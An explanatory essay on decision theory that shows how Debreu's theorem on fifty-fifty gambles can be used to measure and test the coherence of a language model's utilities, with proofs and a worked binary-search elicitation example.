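# Measuring an AI agent's utilities with fifty-fifty gambles, and testing whether its choices are coherent

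## Utility, lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that an agent prefers one outcome to another exactly when the first has the higher number. Economists and philosophers developed the idea for people, and researchers now apply it to language models by giving a model pairs of outcomes and recording which it picks. Getting numbers that carry more information than a ranking is harder. The standard method, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory, uses gambles with any probability from zero to one. The economist Gerard Debreu later proved that fifty-fifty gambles are enough.

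We can use such numbers to predict how the agent will make trade-offs it has not yet been offered, and how much risk it will take for a better outcome. This matters to anyone who delegates decisions to a language model because, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a user cannot specify her preferences in advance for every decision the model will face.

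### From a ranking to a scale

An agent weakly prefers A to B if it ranks A at least as high as B. If it also ranks B at least as high as A, it is indifferent between them; otherwise it strictly prefers A. When an agent can rank a finite set of options from top to bottom without cycles, we can always assign numbers to the options so that higher-ranked options get higher numbers. Many different sets of numbers will fit. If the agent strictly prefers A to B and B to C, their utilities could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1. These numbers are called ordinal utilities because only their order is meaningful.

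Ordinal utilities are no use for evaluating gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares gamble X, a coin toss between outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, with gamble Y, a coin toss between outcomes with ordinal utilities 0 and 5. X averages 3 and Y averages 2.5, so X looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, so the new numbers are just as good as the old ones, but Y now averages 5 and looks better than X.

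The same encyclopedia entry describes a person who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Bangkok might be almost as good as Cardiff and far better than Amsterdam, or it might be barely better than Amsterdam. Her ranking is the same in both cases, so asking her again which city she prefers can't distinguish them. Cardinal utility can, because it is a numerical scale of value on which differences can be compared. Only the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, much as they are for a temperature scale.

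Many economists once doubted that there was any numerical utility to measure. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, recounts how these "ordinalists" wanted to abandon numerical utility altogether, which would have left a rational agent with nothing to average. In 1926 Frank Ramsey pointed out that choices under uncertainty reveal more about an agent's utilities than just how it ranks the outcomes. Von Neumann later rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version.

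### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with only one possible outcome, and the outcomes of a lottery may themselves be lotteries. The notation pA + (1 − p)C means a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, so ½A + ½C is an equal-chance lottery. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For pA + (1 − p)C it is p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C).

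An agent's certainty equivalent for a lottery is the sure outcome that it values exactly as much as the lottery. Suppose a coin toss pays $100 or nothing, and the agent would trade it for $40 but for no less. Then $40 is the certainty equivalent. Economists call this agent risk averse because $40 is less than the $50 that the coin toss pays on average.

Why should an agent value a lottery at its expected utility, though, when it could give extra attention to the worst prize, or to the spread? Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility from conditions on preferences alone. In the modern version there are four:

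- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. A person with no view at all on Bangkok against a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, not even the view that they are equally good, violates it.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B for the agent, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Preferring Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff violates it.
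- Continuity: if the agent ranks A over B over C, some probability p makes it indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C. A person who would accept no risk of death, however tiny, for the sake of $10 violates it.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok must also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to one between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

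Continuity is more plausible than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

Independence has caused far more argument. It was not listed among the original 1944 axioms. According to the HET Website's *The Early Debates*, Jacob Marschak and Paul Samuelson each proposed it in the early 1950s, and Edmond Malinvaud then showed that the 1944 axioms implied it. One early complaint was that independence ignored goods that go well together, but prizes in a lottery exclude each other, so one cannot complement another. Suppose one travel agency gives away a trip to Paris and another a trip to London, and both then announce that a fifth of winners will get London theatre vouchers instead. The vouchers don't make the London agency more attractive, because a winner gets either the vouchers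 or the trip, never both.

A more serious problem is that people break the axiom. The economist Maurice Allais produced the best-known case in 1953. Offer people $100 for certain, or else a lottery with a 10% chance of $500, an 89% chance of $100 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most take the certain $100. Then offer them an 11% chance of $100 or a 10% chance of $500, with nothing otherwise. Most now go for the $500. If these people were maximising expected utility, taking the certain $100 would mean that

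0.11·u($100) > 0.10·u($500) + 0.01·u($0),

and going for the $500 would mean the same inequality with its sign reversed. No assignment of utilities satisfies both. Whether such people are making a mistake is a separate dispute about what rationality requires.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that U can be replaced only by t + sU, for any number t and any positive s, in the notation of *A unified derivation of classical subjective expected utility models through cardinal utility* (Wakker and Zank, 1999). Even two outcomes allow infinitely many lotteries, yet one number per outcome is enough to fix the agent's preferences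 over all of them. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) singles this out as the interesting part of the result.

Changing the zero and unit of a utility scale preserves the ratios between differences in utility, for instance that the step from C to B is three times the step from B to A. It does not preserve the individual numbers, so there is no fact about whether an agent's utility for an outcome is exactly 5, or zero. Two agents' scales also can't be compared without further assumptions. If an outcome is at 0.9 on one language model's scale and 0.6 on another's, it does not follow that the first model values it more, since the two scales have different end points.

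The agent's preferences between lotteries are only a ranking. If a utility function has no negative values, squaring every lottery's expected utility leaves that ranking unchanged. The outcome utilities are cardinal only because the theorist requires a lottery's value to be the probability-weighted average of its prizes' values. So u measures strength of preference in the sense that matters for choices under risk. Showing that u measures how much the agent wants something in any other sense requires a further argument.

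### Reading a utility off a probability

The usual way to measure utilities follows directly from the theorem. Let A be the best outcome, C the worst, and B the outcome to be measured. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The experimenter offers the agent a choice between B for certain and the lottery pA + (1 − p)C, raising p if the agent takes B and lowering it if the agent takes the lottery. By continuity, the agent is indifferent at some p. The lottery's expected utility is then p·1 + (1 − p)·0 = p, so u(B) = p.

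If the holidaymaker is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If the analyst had set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, which is still three quarters of the way up.

We can use these numbers to predict how the agent will choose between lotteries it has never seen. Suppose u(B) = 0.75 and a fourth outcome D has u(D) = 0.2. By independence, we can replace B in the lottery ½B + ½D with a 0.75 chance of A, and D with a 0.2 chance of A, with C otherwise in both cases. This gives a 0.475 chance of A in total. The agent should therefore prefer a 50% chance of A to ½B + ½D, and prefer ½B + ½D to a 45% chance of A. If it doesn't, at least one of the axioms has failed or the agent has made an error.

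Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, call this the probability-equivalent method. In the certainty-equivalent method, the analyst holds the lottery fixed and varies the sure outcome instead. Both methods give the right utilities if the agent maximises expected utility, makes no errors and takes the stated probabilities at face value. Suppose instead that an agent treats a stated probability of 0.37 as 0.45. If it is indifferent between B and a stated 37% chance of A, the analyst records u(B) = 0.37 when the utility guiding the agent's choices is 0.45, and cannot detect the error from that answer alone.

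McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, complained that conventional methods produce different utility functions depending on which probabilities the analyst uses. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked the same subjects linked probability-equivalence and certainty-equivalence questions and found serious inconsistencies in all four experiments. Their test allowed for distorted probabilities, so these could not fully explain the inconsistencies. They favoured the explanation that when the analyst varies the probability, subjects treat the sure outcome as a reference point, so they see the lottery as a mixture of gains and losses and become more cautious.

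A language model receives a probability as text in a prompt, and whether it gives "37%" the proper weight has to be tested. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) uses an unknown parameter for how much decision weights differ from the stated probabilities. Equal-chance lotteries require less of the model, because it only has to give two prizes equal weight.

### What counts as a choice for a trained system

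The most common way to elicit a preference from a language model is a forced choice, in which the model must pick one of two labelled options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models two descriptions of the world and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The models were told to reply with a single letter. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Because the order of the options can affect a model's answer, the researchers asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

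Buchanan and Foster described each investment by its expected return and the standard deviation of that return, and took one token of output (a word or piece of a word) as the model's choice. Where they had access to a model's internals, they read the scores it gives each possible token instead of sampling an answer. These scores determine how likely the model is to choose each option. Buchanan and Foster compare one-token answers to fast, associative human judgement, so a model might well choose differently if allowed to reason first.

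Forced choice also makes the completeness axiom very easy to satisfy, because the agent has to pick something and whatever it picks counts as its preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on pairs of values such as truthfulness and privacy, and also let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers were one of those two. Abstract values lead to "depends" more often than concrete outcomes do, so these rates probably overstate the problem for choices such as one between two investments. Still, forced choices may hide a good deal of indifference, or the lack of any preference.

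These answers also have no consequences for the model. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which an agent reports, from revealed preferences, which its actual choices show. The two often differ in people. Researchers disagree about where the boundary lies for language models. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, count a choice as revealed when the model faces a concrete scenario rather than a general question. One of their scenarios puts the model in control of a runaway trolley. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that such scenarios are still hypothetical. In their experiments, 20 models named one of two tasks on the first line of the reply and then had to start doing it. The tasks included sorting lists alphabetically, answering questions from the website Quora and doing pieces of professional work.

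The objection seems right, and experimenters can meet the stricter standard when the outcomes are tasks. They can even run a real lottery by tossing a coin after the model has chosen and assigning whichever task comes up. They can also study choices inside a game. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck in which a model played for points but incurred a penalty, such as shutdown, if it earned the maximum. However, that penalty existed only within the game. Experimenters can't deliver an outcome like a 10% fall in global poverty, so they can only measure stated preferences about it.

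## Debreu's theorem on equal-chance lotteries

### Ramsey's one-half event

An agent that turns down a bet on rain may think rain unlikely, or it may not care much about the prize. Choices between gambles depend on both beliefs and values, so it is hard to infer either from a choice. Ramsey found a way to separate them in *Truth and probability* (Ramsey, 1931), written in 1926 and published after his death. He proposed first finding an event that the agent believes to degree one half, then using gambles on that event to measure how much the agent values everything else, and finally measuring its degrees of belief in other events.

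The agent must not care about the event for its own sake. Ramsey called such propositions "ethically neutral", and Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, offers a dust storm on Mars as an example. Suppose an agent would rather have sun than snow tomorrow. One gamble gives it sun if the dust storm happens and snow if it doesn't. The other gives it snow if the storm happens and sun if it doesn't. If the agent is indifferent between these gambles, it must think the storm exactly as likely as not, since otherwise it would pick the one that puts sun on the likelier side. With p for its degree of belief in the storm, indifference means that

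p·u(sun) + (1 − p)·u(snow) = p·u(snow) + (1 − p)·u(sun),

which simplifies to (2p − 1)(u(sun) − u(snow)) = 0. The two utilities differ, so p = ½. The argument never uses a stated probability, and it doesn't matter what the two utilities are.

A coin toss usually works as the event. Bradley points out that no event is neutral towards every prospect, because someone whose prize depends on a coin landing heads cares how it lands. But Ramsey's method only requires that the agent not care how the coin lands when the ordinary outcomes stay the same.

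Once we have a one-half event, we can use a single choice to compare two differences in utility. Suppose the agent prefers a coin toss between A and D to a coin toss between B and C. Then u(A) + u(D) > u(B) + u(C), so u(A) − u(B) > u(C) − u(D), which means the step from B up to A is bigger than the step from D up to C. If the holidaymaker would rather have Bangkok for certain than a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, then Bangkok is closer in utility to Cardiff than to Amsterdam.

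Ramsey listed axioms under which this way of comparing differences yields a numerical scale, but he only sketched the proof. He thought that filling in the details would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result that was valid to only two. One of his axioms is hard to understand as he wrote it, but Bradley shows that it amounts to transitivity for differences, meaning that if one difference in value is at least as big as a second, and the second is at least as big as a third, then the first is at least as big as the third. The same condition, in different notation, is central to Debreu's theorem.

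### The statement

Debreu proved the theorem in *Cardinal Utility for Even-chance Mixtures of Pairs of Sure Prospects* (Debreu, 1959). He returned to it in his 1960 paper *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, reprinted 1983), where he used one piece of geometry to study equal-chance lotteries, agents whose choices are random, and options made up of independent factors.

Write (a, b) for the equal-chance lottery ½a + ½b, so that (a, a) is just a for certain. Write ≽ for "at least as good as" and ~ for indifference. Let the sure outcomes form a connected and separable space. Suppose that the agent's preference over all pairs of outcomes is complete, transitive and continuous, that (a, b) and (b, a) count as the same lottery, and that for any outcomes a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂ and b₃,

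if (a₁, b₂) ≽ (a₂, b₁) and (a₂, b₃) ≽ (a₃, b₂), then (a₁, b₃) ≽ (a₃, b₁).

Then there is a continuous function u on the sure outcomes such that

(a, b) ≽ (c, d) exactly when u(a) + u(b) ≥ u(c) + u(d),

and u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. The expected utility of (a, b) is half of u(a) + u(b), so the agent behaves as an expected-utility maximiser over every equal-chance lottery.

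**Connected and separable.** A space is connected if we can't split it into two parts with a gap between them. The amounts of money from $0 to $100 form a connected space. The amounts from $0 to $40 together with those from $60 to $100 don't, and neither does a list of separate items, such as the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues put to language models. A space is separable if some countable set of outcomes comes arbitrarily close to every outcome, as the fractions do among the real numbers. This limits how large the space can be. We can do without separability, because Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, proves the underlying result for connected spaces of any size.

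**Continuous.** If every lottery in a sequence is at least as good as some fixed lottery, and the prizes in the sequence approach a limit, then the lottery with the limiting prizes must also be at least as good as the fixed one. The same goes for "at least as bad". An agent violates continuity if it compares lotteries by their worse prize and looks at the better prize only to break ties. It prefers a sure $5 to a coin toss between $4.99 and $100, and still does if the lower prize rises to $4.999, but it switches to the coin toss when the lower prize reaches exactly $5.

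The displayed condition on six outcomes is usually called **double cancellation** because two terms drop out. Suppose an agent weakly prefers a coin toss between $100 and $40 to one between $50 and $70, and weakly prefers a toss between $50 and $15 to one between $20 and $40. The $50 and the $40 each appear once on the preferred side and once on the other side, so they cancel. The agent should then weakly prefer a toss between $100 and $15 to one between $20 and $70.

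The reason is easier to see in terms of steps in utility. The agent's first choice implies that the step from $50 to $100 is at least as big as the step from $40 to $70. Its second choice implies that the step from $20 to $50 is at least as big as the step from $15 to $40. Adding these comparisons shows that the full step from $20 to $100 must be at least as big as the full step from $15 to $70.

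### Why expected utility implies double cancellation

This direction of the theorem takes two lines. If u represents the agent's preferences, the two premises mean that

u(a₁) + u(b₂) ≥ u(a₂) + u(b₁) and u(a₂) + u(b₃) ≥ u(a₃) + u(b₂).

When we add the inequalities, u(a₂) and u(b₂) appear on both sides. Subtracting them leaves u(a₁) + u(b₃) ≥ u(a₃) + u(b₁), which is the conclusion of double cancellation.

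This argument holds even if the outcomes don't form a continuum and u isn't continuous. So if an agent satisfies both premises and strictly prefers (a₃, b₁) to (a₁, b₃), it cannot be maximising the expectation of any utility function, provided that the three choices reflect its real preferences. It is harder to go in the other direction and derive a u from the absence of such violations.

### Where the symmetry of (a, b) and (b, a) enters

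Under the symmetry condition, a coin toss between a and b is the same as a coin toss between b and a. This can fail in practice, because someone has to attach one prize to heads and the other to tails, and the agent may not think the coin is fair. If it thinks heads has a 60% chance, it ranks the gamble "a on heads, b on tails" by 0.6u(a) + 0.4u(b). This agent satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and double cancellation, as we can check by adding inequalities as before. It violates only the symmetry condition, and the theorem's conclusion is false for it.

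Symmetry is therefore Ramsey's test for a one-half event, applied to every pair of prizes. It also does some work inside the proof. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, derives the equal-chance theorem from Debreu's more general result on two factors, which yields two functions, one for each position, with (a, b) ranked by u₁(a) + u₂(b). If (a, b) ~ (b, a), then

u₁(a) + u₂(b) = u₁(b) + u₂(a), and so u₁(a) − u₂(a) = u₁(b) − u₂(b).

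This holds for all a and b, so u₁ and u₂ differ only by a constant. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking, so we can use one function u in both places.

Symmetry also makes one of Wakker's assumptions unnecessary. In the two-factor version of the theorem, Wakker has to assume separately that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what they have in common. For coin tosses, this follows from double cancellation and symmetry. Suppose (A, C) ≽ (B, C), and we want to replace the common prize C with D. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be A, C and D, and let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be B, C and D. The premises of double cancellation are then (A, C) ≽ (C, B), which is what we supposed with the second pair reversed, and (C, D) ≽ (D, C), which is true by symmetry. The conclusion is (A, D) ≽ (D, B), which by symmetry means (A, D) ≽ (B, D). This is a form of the independence axiom restricted to coin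 tosses, so the theorem still relies on a version of the most controversial von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom. It excludes, for instance, an agent that judges each lottery only by its worse prize, because that agent is indifferent between ($30, $10) and ($20, $10) but prefers ($30, $50) to ($20, $50).

### Straightening the indifference curves

Debreu's own proof is geometrical. Suppose for simplicity that the outcomes are amounts of money and the agent prefers more to less. Each lottery (a, b) is a point, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis. Sure outcomes lie on the diagonal, where a = b. Lotteries the agent values equally form an indifference curve, which slopes downwards because a smaller first prize must be offset by a larger second prize.

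Three families of curves now cover the picture. The vertical lines join lotteries with the same first prize, the horizontal lines join those with the same second prize, and the indifference curves are the third family. Each point lies on exactly one curve from each family, and two curves from different families cross at most once. Mathematicians call this arrangement a 3-web.

We can find the utilities if we can stretch and squeeze the picture so that each of the three families becomes a set of parallel straight lines. We can then adjust the straightened picture until the vertical and horizontal lines meet at right angles and the indifference lines slope at 45 degrees. A lottery's new coordinates are the utilities u₁(a) and u₂(b), and their sum is the same for all lotteries on the same indifference line. Conversely, if u₁ and u₂ exist, using them to mark off the axes makes the indifference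 curves straight.

In general the answer is no, since we can draw indifference curves that no amount of stretching will straighten. The obstacle shows up in a figure with six sides. Choose a lottery (a₂, b₂) as the centre and a first prize a₁ somewhat below a₂. Find b₃ such that (a₁, b₃) is on the same indifference curve as the centre. Find b₁ such that (a₂, b₁) ~ (a₁, b₂). Finally, find a₃ such that (a₃, b₁) is on the centre's indifference curve. There is nothing left to choose, and we have six lotteries around the centre:

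(a₁, b₂), (a₂, b₁), (a₃, b₁), (a₃, b₂), (a₂, b₃), (a₁, b₃).

The path through these points in order and back to the start follows an indifference curve, a horizontal line and a vertical line, then goes from (a₃, b₂) to (a₂, b₃), and then follows another horizontal line and another vertical line. The hexagon closes if the move from (a₃, b₂) to (a₂, b₃) also follows an indifference curve. It does on ordinary squared paper, with the a's and b's at 1, 2 and 3 and indifference lines joining points with equal totals, because 3 + 2 = 2 + 3. With arbitrary curves, the two points could easily lie on different indifference curves.

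Double cancellation prevents this. Apply it in both directions, and we get a version for indifference, known as the Thomsen condition. Consider these three statements:

(a₁, b₂) ~ (a₂, b₁),
(a₁, b₃) ~ (a₃, b₁),
(a₂, b₃) ~ (a₃, b₂).

Under the Thomsen condition, any two of them imply the third. We built the hexagon so that the top two are true, so the third is also true and the hexagon closes.

The rest follows from Blaschke's theorem that a 3-web is equivalent to three families of parallel lines if and only if every such hexagon closes (as stated in *Curvature of Poisson pencils in dimension three*, 2012). *New examples of hexagonal webs of circles* (2013) illustrates the easy direction with lines parallel to the three sides of a triangle, which automatically form closed hexagons. For the harder direction, we can think of one closed hexagon as a piece of triangular graph paper. Further hexagons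 extend the paper outwards, and smaller ones make its grid finer, until the lines fill the picture.

The German geometer Gerhard Thomsen published the first version in 1927, in a paper that *An invitation to web geometry* (2011) treats as the start of web geometry. His proof required the curves to be smooth. Wilhelm Blaschke later removed that assumption, which matters here because we have no reason to think an agent's indifference curves are differentiable. Ramsey had stated his own version of the condition in 1926, as an axiom about preference. Bradley restates the axiom using weak preference, but Ramsey used indifference, and his axiom becomes the Thomsen condition once we swap the two prizes in some of the gambles.

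### Building the scale by equal steps

The geometrical proof shows that u exists but doesn't make it obvious how to find it. Fishburn gives a more hands-on proof in detail for two factors. This proof is simpler for coin tosses because it needs only one scale. The main idea is to find outcomes that are equally spaced in utility and then keep halving the spaces.

We start with two outcomes c and d, where d is strictly better, and set u(c) = 0 and u(d) = 1. We need an outcome m that the agent values as much as the coin toss (c, d). Call an outcome "high" if it is at least as good as the toss, and "low" if the toss is at least as good as it. By completeness, every outcome is high or low. Since d is high and c is low, neither set is empty. By continuity, each set includes its own boundary. A connected space cannot be split into two non-empty sets that each include their own boundary and have no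 outcome in common. So some outcome m is both high and low, which means that (m, m) ~ (c, d). This m is the utility midpoint. Any function that represents the preference must satisfy 2u(m) = u(c) + u(d), so u(m) = ½.

Let q be the midpoint of c and m, and let r be the midpoint of m and d. They should get utilities ¼ and ¾, but we found them from separate coin tosses, so we still have to show that the step from c to q equals the step from m to r. Suppose the step from c to q is bigger. Because q and r are midpoints, the step from q to m equals the step from c to q, and the step from r to d equals the step from m to r. Both halves of the lower interval are therefore bigger than both halves of the upper one. By double cancellation, we can lay the halves end to end and conclude that the step from c to m is bigger than the step from m to d, which contradicts the choice of m. The same reasoning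 rules out the step from c to q being smaller. Equal intervals therefore have equal halves, and the argument applies again at every later stage.

After n rounds of halving, there are 2ⁿ + 1 equally spaced marks from c to d, labelled x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. Because the steps are equal, the agent is indifferent to moving one prize up a mark and the other down a mark, so (xᵢ, xⱼ) ~ (xᵢ₊₁, xⱼ₋₁). All lotteries with the same total i + j are therefore equally good. Raising either prize makes a lottery better, so the agent ranks these lotteries by i + j, that is, by the sum of the utilities.

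Most outcomes never become marks, however many times we halve. To place them, we need to know that equal steps, however small, eventually pass any given outcome. *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* gives an argument for this in proving a closely related theorem about utility differences.

That 2021 paper supposes that equally spaced outcomes a₀, a₁, a₂, … never get past some outcome. Then there is a lowest outcome z that none of them passes. Let w be the midpoint of a₀ and z. Since w is below z, some aₖ must pass w. But a₂ₖ is twice as far from a₀ as aₖ, so it must pass z, which contradicts the choice of z.

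So if one outcome is strictly better than another, marks will eventually fall between them, because their difference is at least some definite fraction of the distance from c to d. Each outcome between c and d therefore has its own place among the marks, and we can take its utility to be the limit of the marks below it. Above d, if some outcome e satisfies (c, e) ~ (d, d), then u(e) = 2, and we continue upwards in this way until the outcomes run out. The same procedure works downwards from c. Continuity then extends the ranking by u(a) + u(b) from the marks to all lotteries.

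The construction also shows that u is unique once we choose the utilities of c and d, because those two values determine all the others. A second function that represents the same preferences must also give each midpoint a utility halfway between those of its endpoints, so if we shift and rescale it to agree with u at c and d, it agrees everywhere. We don't need to assume that the second function is continuous. Wakker proved that when both prizes matter to the agent, any function that represents a continuous preference by adding utilities on a connected space is itself continuous.

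Fishburn also describes a theory that Johann Pfanzagl published in 1959, which starts from the midpoints themselves. Let f(x, y) be the certainty equivalent of a coin toss between x and y. Pfanzagl's main condition, bisymmetry, is that

f(f(x, y), f(z, w)) ~ f(f(x, z), f(y, w)).

For an expected-utility maximiser, each side's utility is the average of the four prizes' utilities, so how we pair the prizes doesn't matter. Under suitable continuity conditions, bisymmetry leads to the same utility scale.

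### What the theorem saves and what it costs

Debreu's theorem only requires an agent to have preferences over coin tosses between two prizes, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's requires preferences over lotteries with any probabilities. An agent that treats a stated probability of 0.37 as 0.45 may still give the two sides of a fair coin equal weight, in which case its error doesn't affect the measurement. The experimenter doesn't have to state a probability at all, since Ramsey's swapping test can identify an event that the agent treats as fifty-fifty.

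The conclusion is also narrower, because it covers only fifty-fifty gambles. An agent could satisfy all of Debreu's conditions and still behave strangely when offered a 1% chance of something. To use u to predict its choices at other probabilities, we have to either assume that it weights those probabilities correctly or measure how it weights them.

Some critics also deny that coin tosses reveal strength of preference at all. Fishburn imagines someone who judges that the step from $0 to $30 is smaller than the step from $40 to $100, and yet prefers a coin toss between $30 and $40 to one between $0 and $100. On Ramsey's definition this person is contradicting herself. Fishburn has no quarrel with her, because her choice of gamble also involves her attitude to taking chances, which has nothing to do with how she compares the two steps. I think

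 the step to $100 is the bigger one, but I would hate to go home with nothing, she might say, and there is nothing incoherent in that. Debreu's u would still predict which coin tosses she takes. It would be a poor guide to the comparison of steps that she makes by introspection.

The theorem's main drawback is that it requires a continuum of outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern need a continuum too, but they get it from the probabilities, so they can measure Bangkok's utility exactly using only gambles between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Debreu fixes the probability at one half, so the outcomes themselves must vary smoothly enough to provide a midpoint wherever the proof requires one.

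The topological conditions are hard to test. Wakker notes that connectedness and separability have no observable consequences on their own, so no set of choices could refute them. Continuity is more troublesome because, combined with the other conditions, it can rule out some patterns of choice, and usually nobody knows exactly which. He prefers an algebraic approach, which replaces the topological conditions with two others. The first, solvability, requires that if adjusting a prize can make a lottery better than some target and can also make it worse, then some adjustment makes it exactly as good. The second requires that equal steps eventually pass any outcome. These conditions are weaker and allow some spaces with gaps, but solvability still requires a rich supply of outcomes.

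For a finite list of outcomes, double cancellation is no longer enough to guarantee a utility function, and the conditions that are enough form an infinite sequence. *A finitistic axiomatization of subjective probability and utility* keeps Ramsey's strategy for finite sets but assumes that the outcomes are equally spaced in utility. Even when a utility function exists, the choices may be consistent with a wide range of utilities. With only the three holidays, the one informative question is whether the agent prefers Bangkok to a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and from the answer we learn only which half of the scale Bangkok is in.

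## Building a utility scale by repeated halving

The halving step in the proof of Debreu's theorem can also be used to measure an agent's utilities. It suits goods that come in degrees, such as money or hours of computing time, because the experimenter can adjust the amount until the agent is indifferent. The agent must always prefer more of the good to less. Otherwise its choices could switch back and forth as the amount rises, and there would be no single point of indifference.

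Suppose an agent's utility for x dollars is u(x) = √x, and we want to recover this curve between $0 and $100 from the agent's choices alone. We set the utility of $0 to 0 and the utility of $100 to 1, which divides every utility by 10. The utility of $64, for example, changes from 8 to 0.8.

### Finding the first midpoint

We start with a coin toss between $100 and $0, which has an expected utility of 0.5, and find its certainty equivalent by binary search. We first offer the agent a choice between the toss and $50 for certain. The agent takes the $50, which has a utility of 0.71, so the certainty equivalent is lower. We then offer $25, the midpoint of the remaining range.

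The $25 is exactly the agent's certainty equivalent, so the agent is indifferent and it doesn't matter which option it picks. If it takes the $25, we next offer $12.50, $18.75, $21.88, $23.44 and $24.22, and it prefers the toss each time. After seven choices we know that the certainty equivalent is between $24.22 and $25. If it takes the toss instead, the search ends between $25 and $25.78. Each choice halves the range, so seven choices shrink it to 1/128 of its original width, or less than 1%.

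Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, used a slower method on 54 language models. They offered a 50% chance of $1,000 against every sure sum from $0 to $500 in steps of $10. They asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options in half of the repetitions. This takes 510 queries per model for one certainty equivalent, while a single binary search over the same list takes six. But the full sweep can reveal whether a model switches back and forth between the gamble and the sure sum as the sum rises. A binary search would miss this because it never returns to a part of the range it has ruled out.

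We could also ask the model for the number directly. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) tells a model that it has $100 and asks for the most it would pay to play a gamble. This takes one query, but a model that is good at arithmetic might calculate the average payout and report that. Some people do the same. In experiments by Wakker and Deneffe, 20 of 81 subjects gave the average when asked to write down the point at which their preference between a gamble and a sure outcome would switch. A model may also go by averages when it makes binary choices, but those choices are at least the behaviour we want to predict.

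### Halving the halves

The next two searches use $25 as a prize. A coin toss between $0 and $25 has an expected utility of 0.25, the same as $6.25 for certain. A toss between $25 and $100 has an expected utility of 0.75, the same as $56.25. A third round halves the four intervals we now have, which gives seven marks between $0 and $100:

| Coin toss between | Certainty equivalent | Utility |
|---|---|---|
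| $0 and $100 | $25 | 0.5 |
| $0 and $25 | $6.25 | 0.25 |
| $25 and $100 | $56.25 | 0.75 |
| $0 and $6.25 | $1.56 | 0.125 |
| $6.25 and $25 | $14.06 | 0.375 |
| $25 and $56.25 | $39.06 | 0.625 |
| $56.25 and $100 | $76.56 | 0.875 |

Finding seven marks with seven choices each takes 49 choices. The certainty equivalent of a toss lies between its two prizes, so later searches can start from a narrower range. If we only need each mark to within a dollar, this cuts the total to 38. But this agent's utility climbs steeply at the bottom of the scale, so a one-dollar error at $1.56 distorts the utilities about seven times as much as one at $76.56. I would therefore keep all seven choices for each mark, so that searches starting from a narrower range locate their marks more precisely.

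We can draw straight lines between the marks to estimate the utilities of the amounts in between. The line from $25 to $39.06 gives $30 a utility of 0.544, and the true figure is 0.548.

The range of outcomes has to be wide enough to show the curve in a person's or model's utility. Wakker and Deneffe chose large outcomes because utility is almost a straight line over small intervals. In *Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations*, Bertani, Diecidue and colleagues measured 60 people's utilities for small sums, starting from $2, and fitted the curve u(x) = xᵞ to each person's answers. The exponent averaged 1.07, which was statistically indistinguishable from 1, the value for a straight line. Fish and colleagues designed a separate set of lotteries for language models, with prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion.

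### Checking the midpoint

If the agent maximises expected utility, its certainty equivalent for a coin toss between $6.25 and $56.25 must be $25 again, because the utility of $25 is 0.5, halfway between the two prizes' utilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The agent has not faced this toss before, so its earlier choices don't guarantee the result. The check is a special case of Pfanzagl's bisymmetry condition. An agent that gives the worse prize in a toss somewhat more than half the weight will fail the check.

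A full check takes another seven choices, but a rough one takes only two. The agent should prefer the toss to $23 for certain, and prefer $27 for certain to the toss. We can't require exact agreement because every search stops a little short of the exact point, so the result could easily be off by a dollar.

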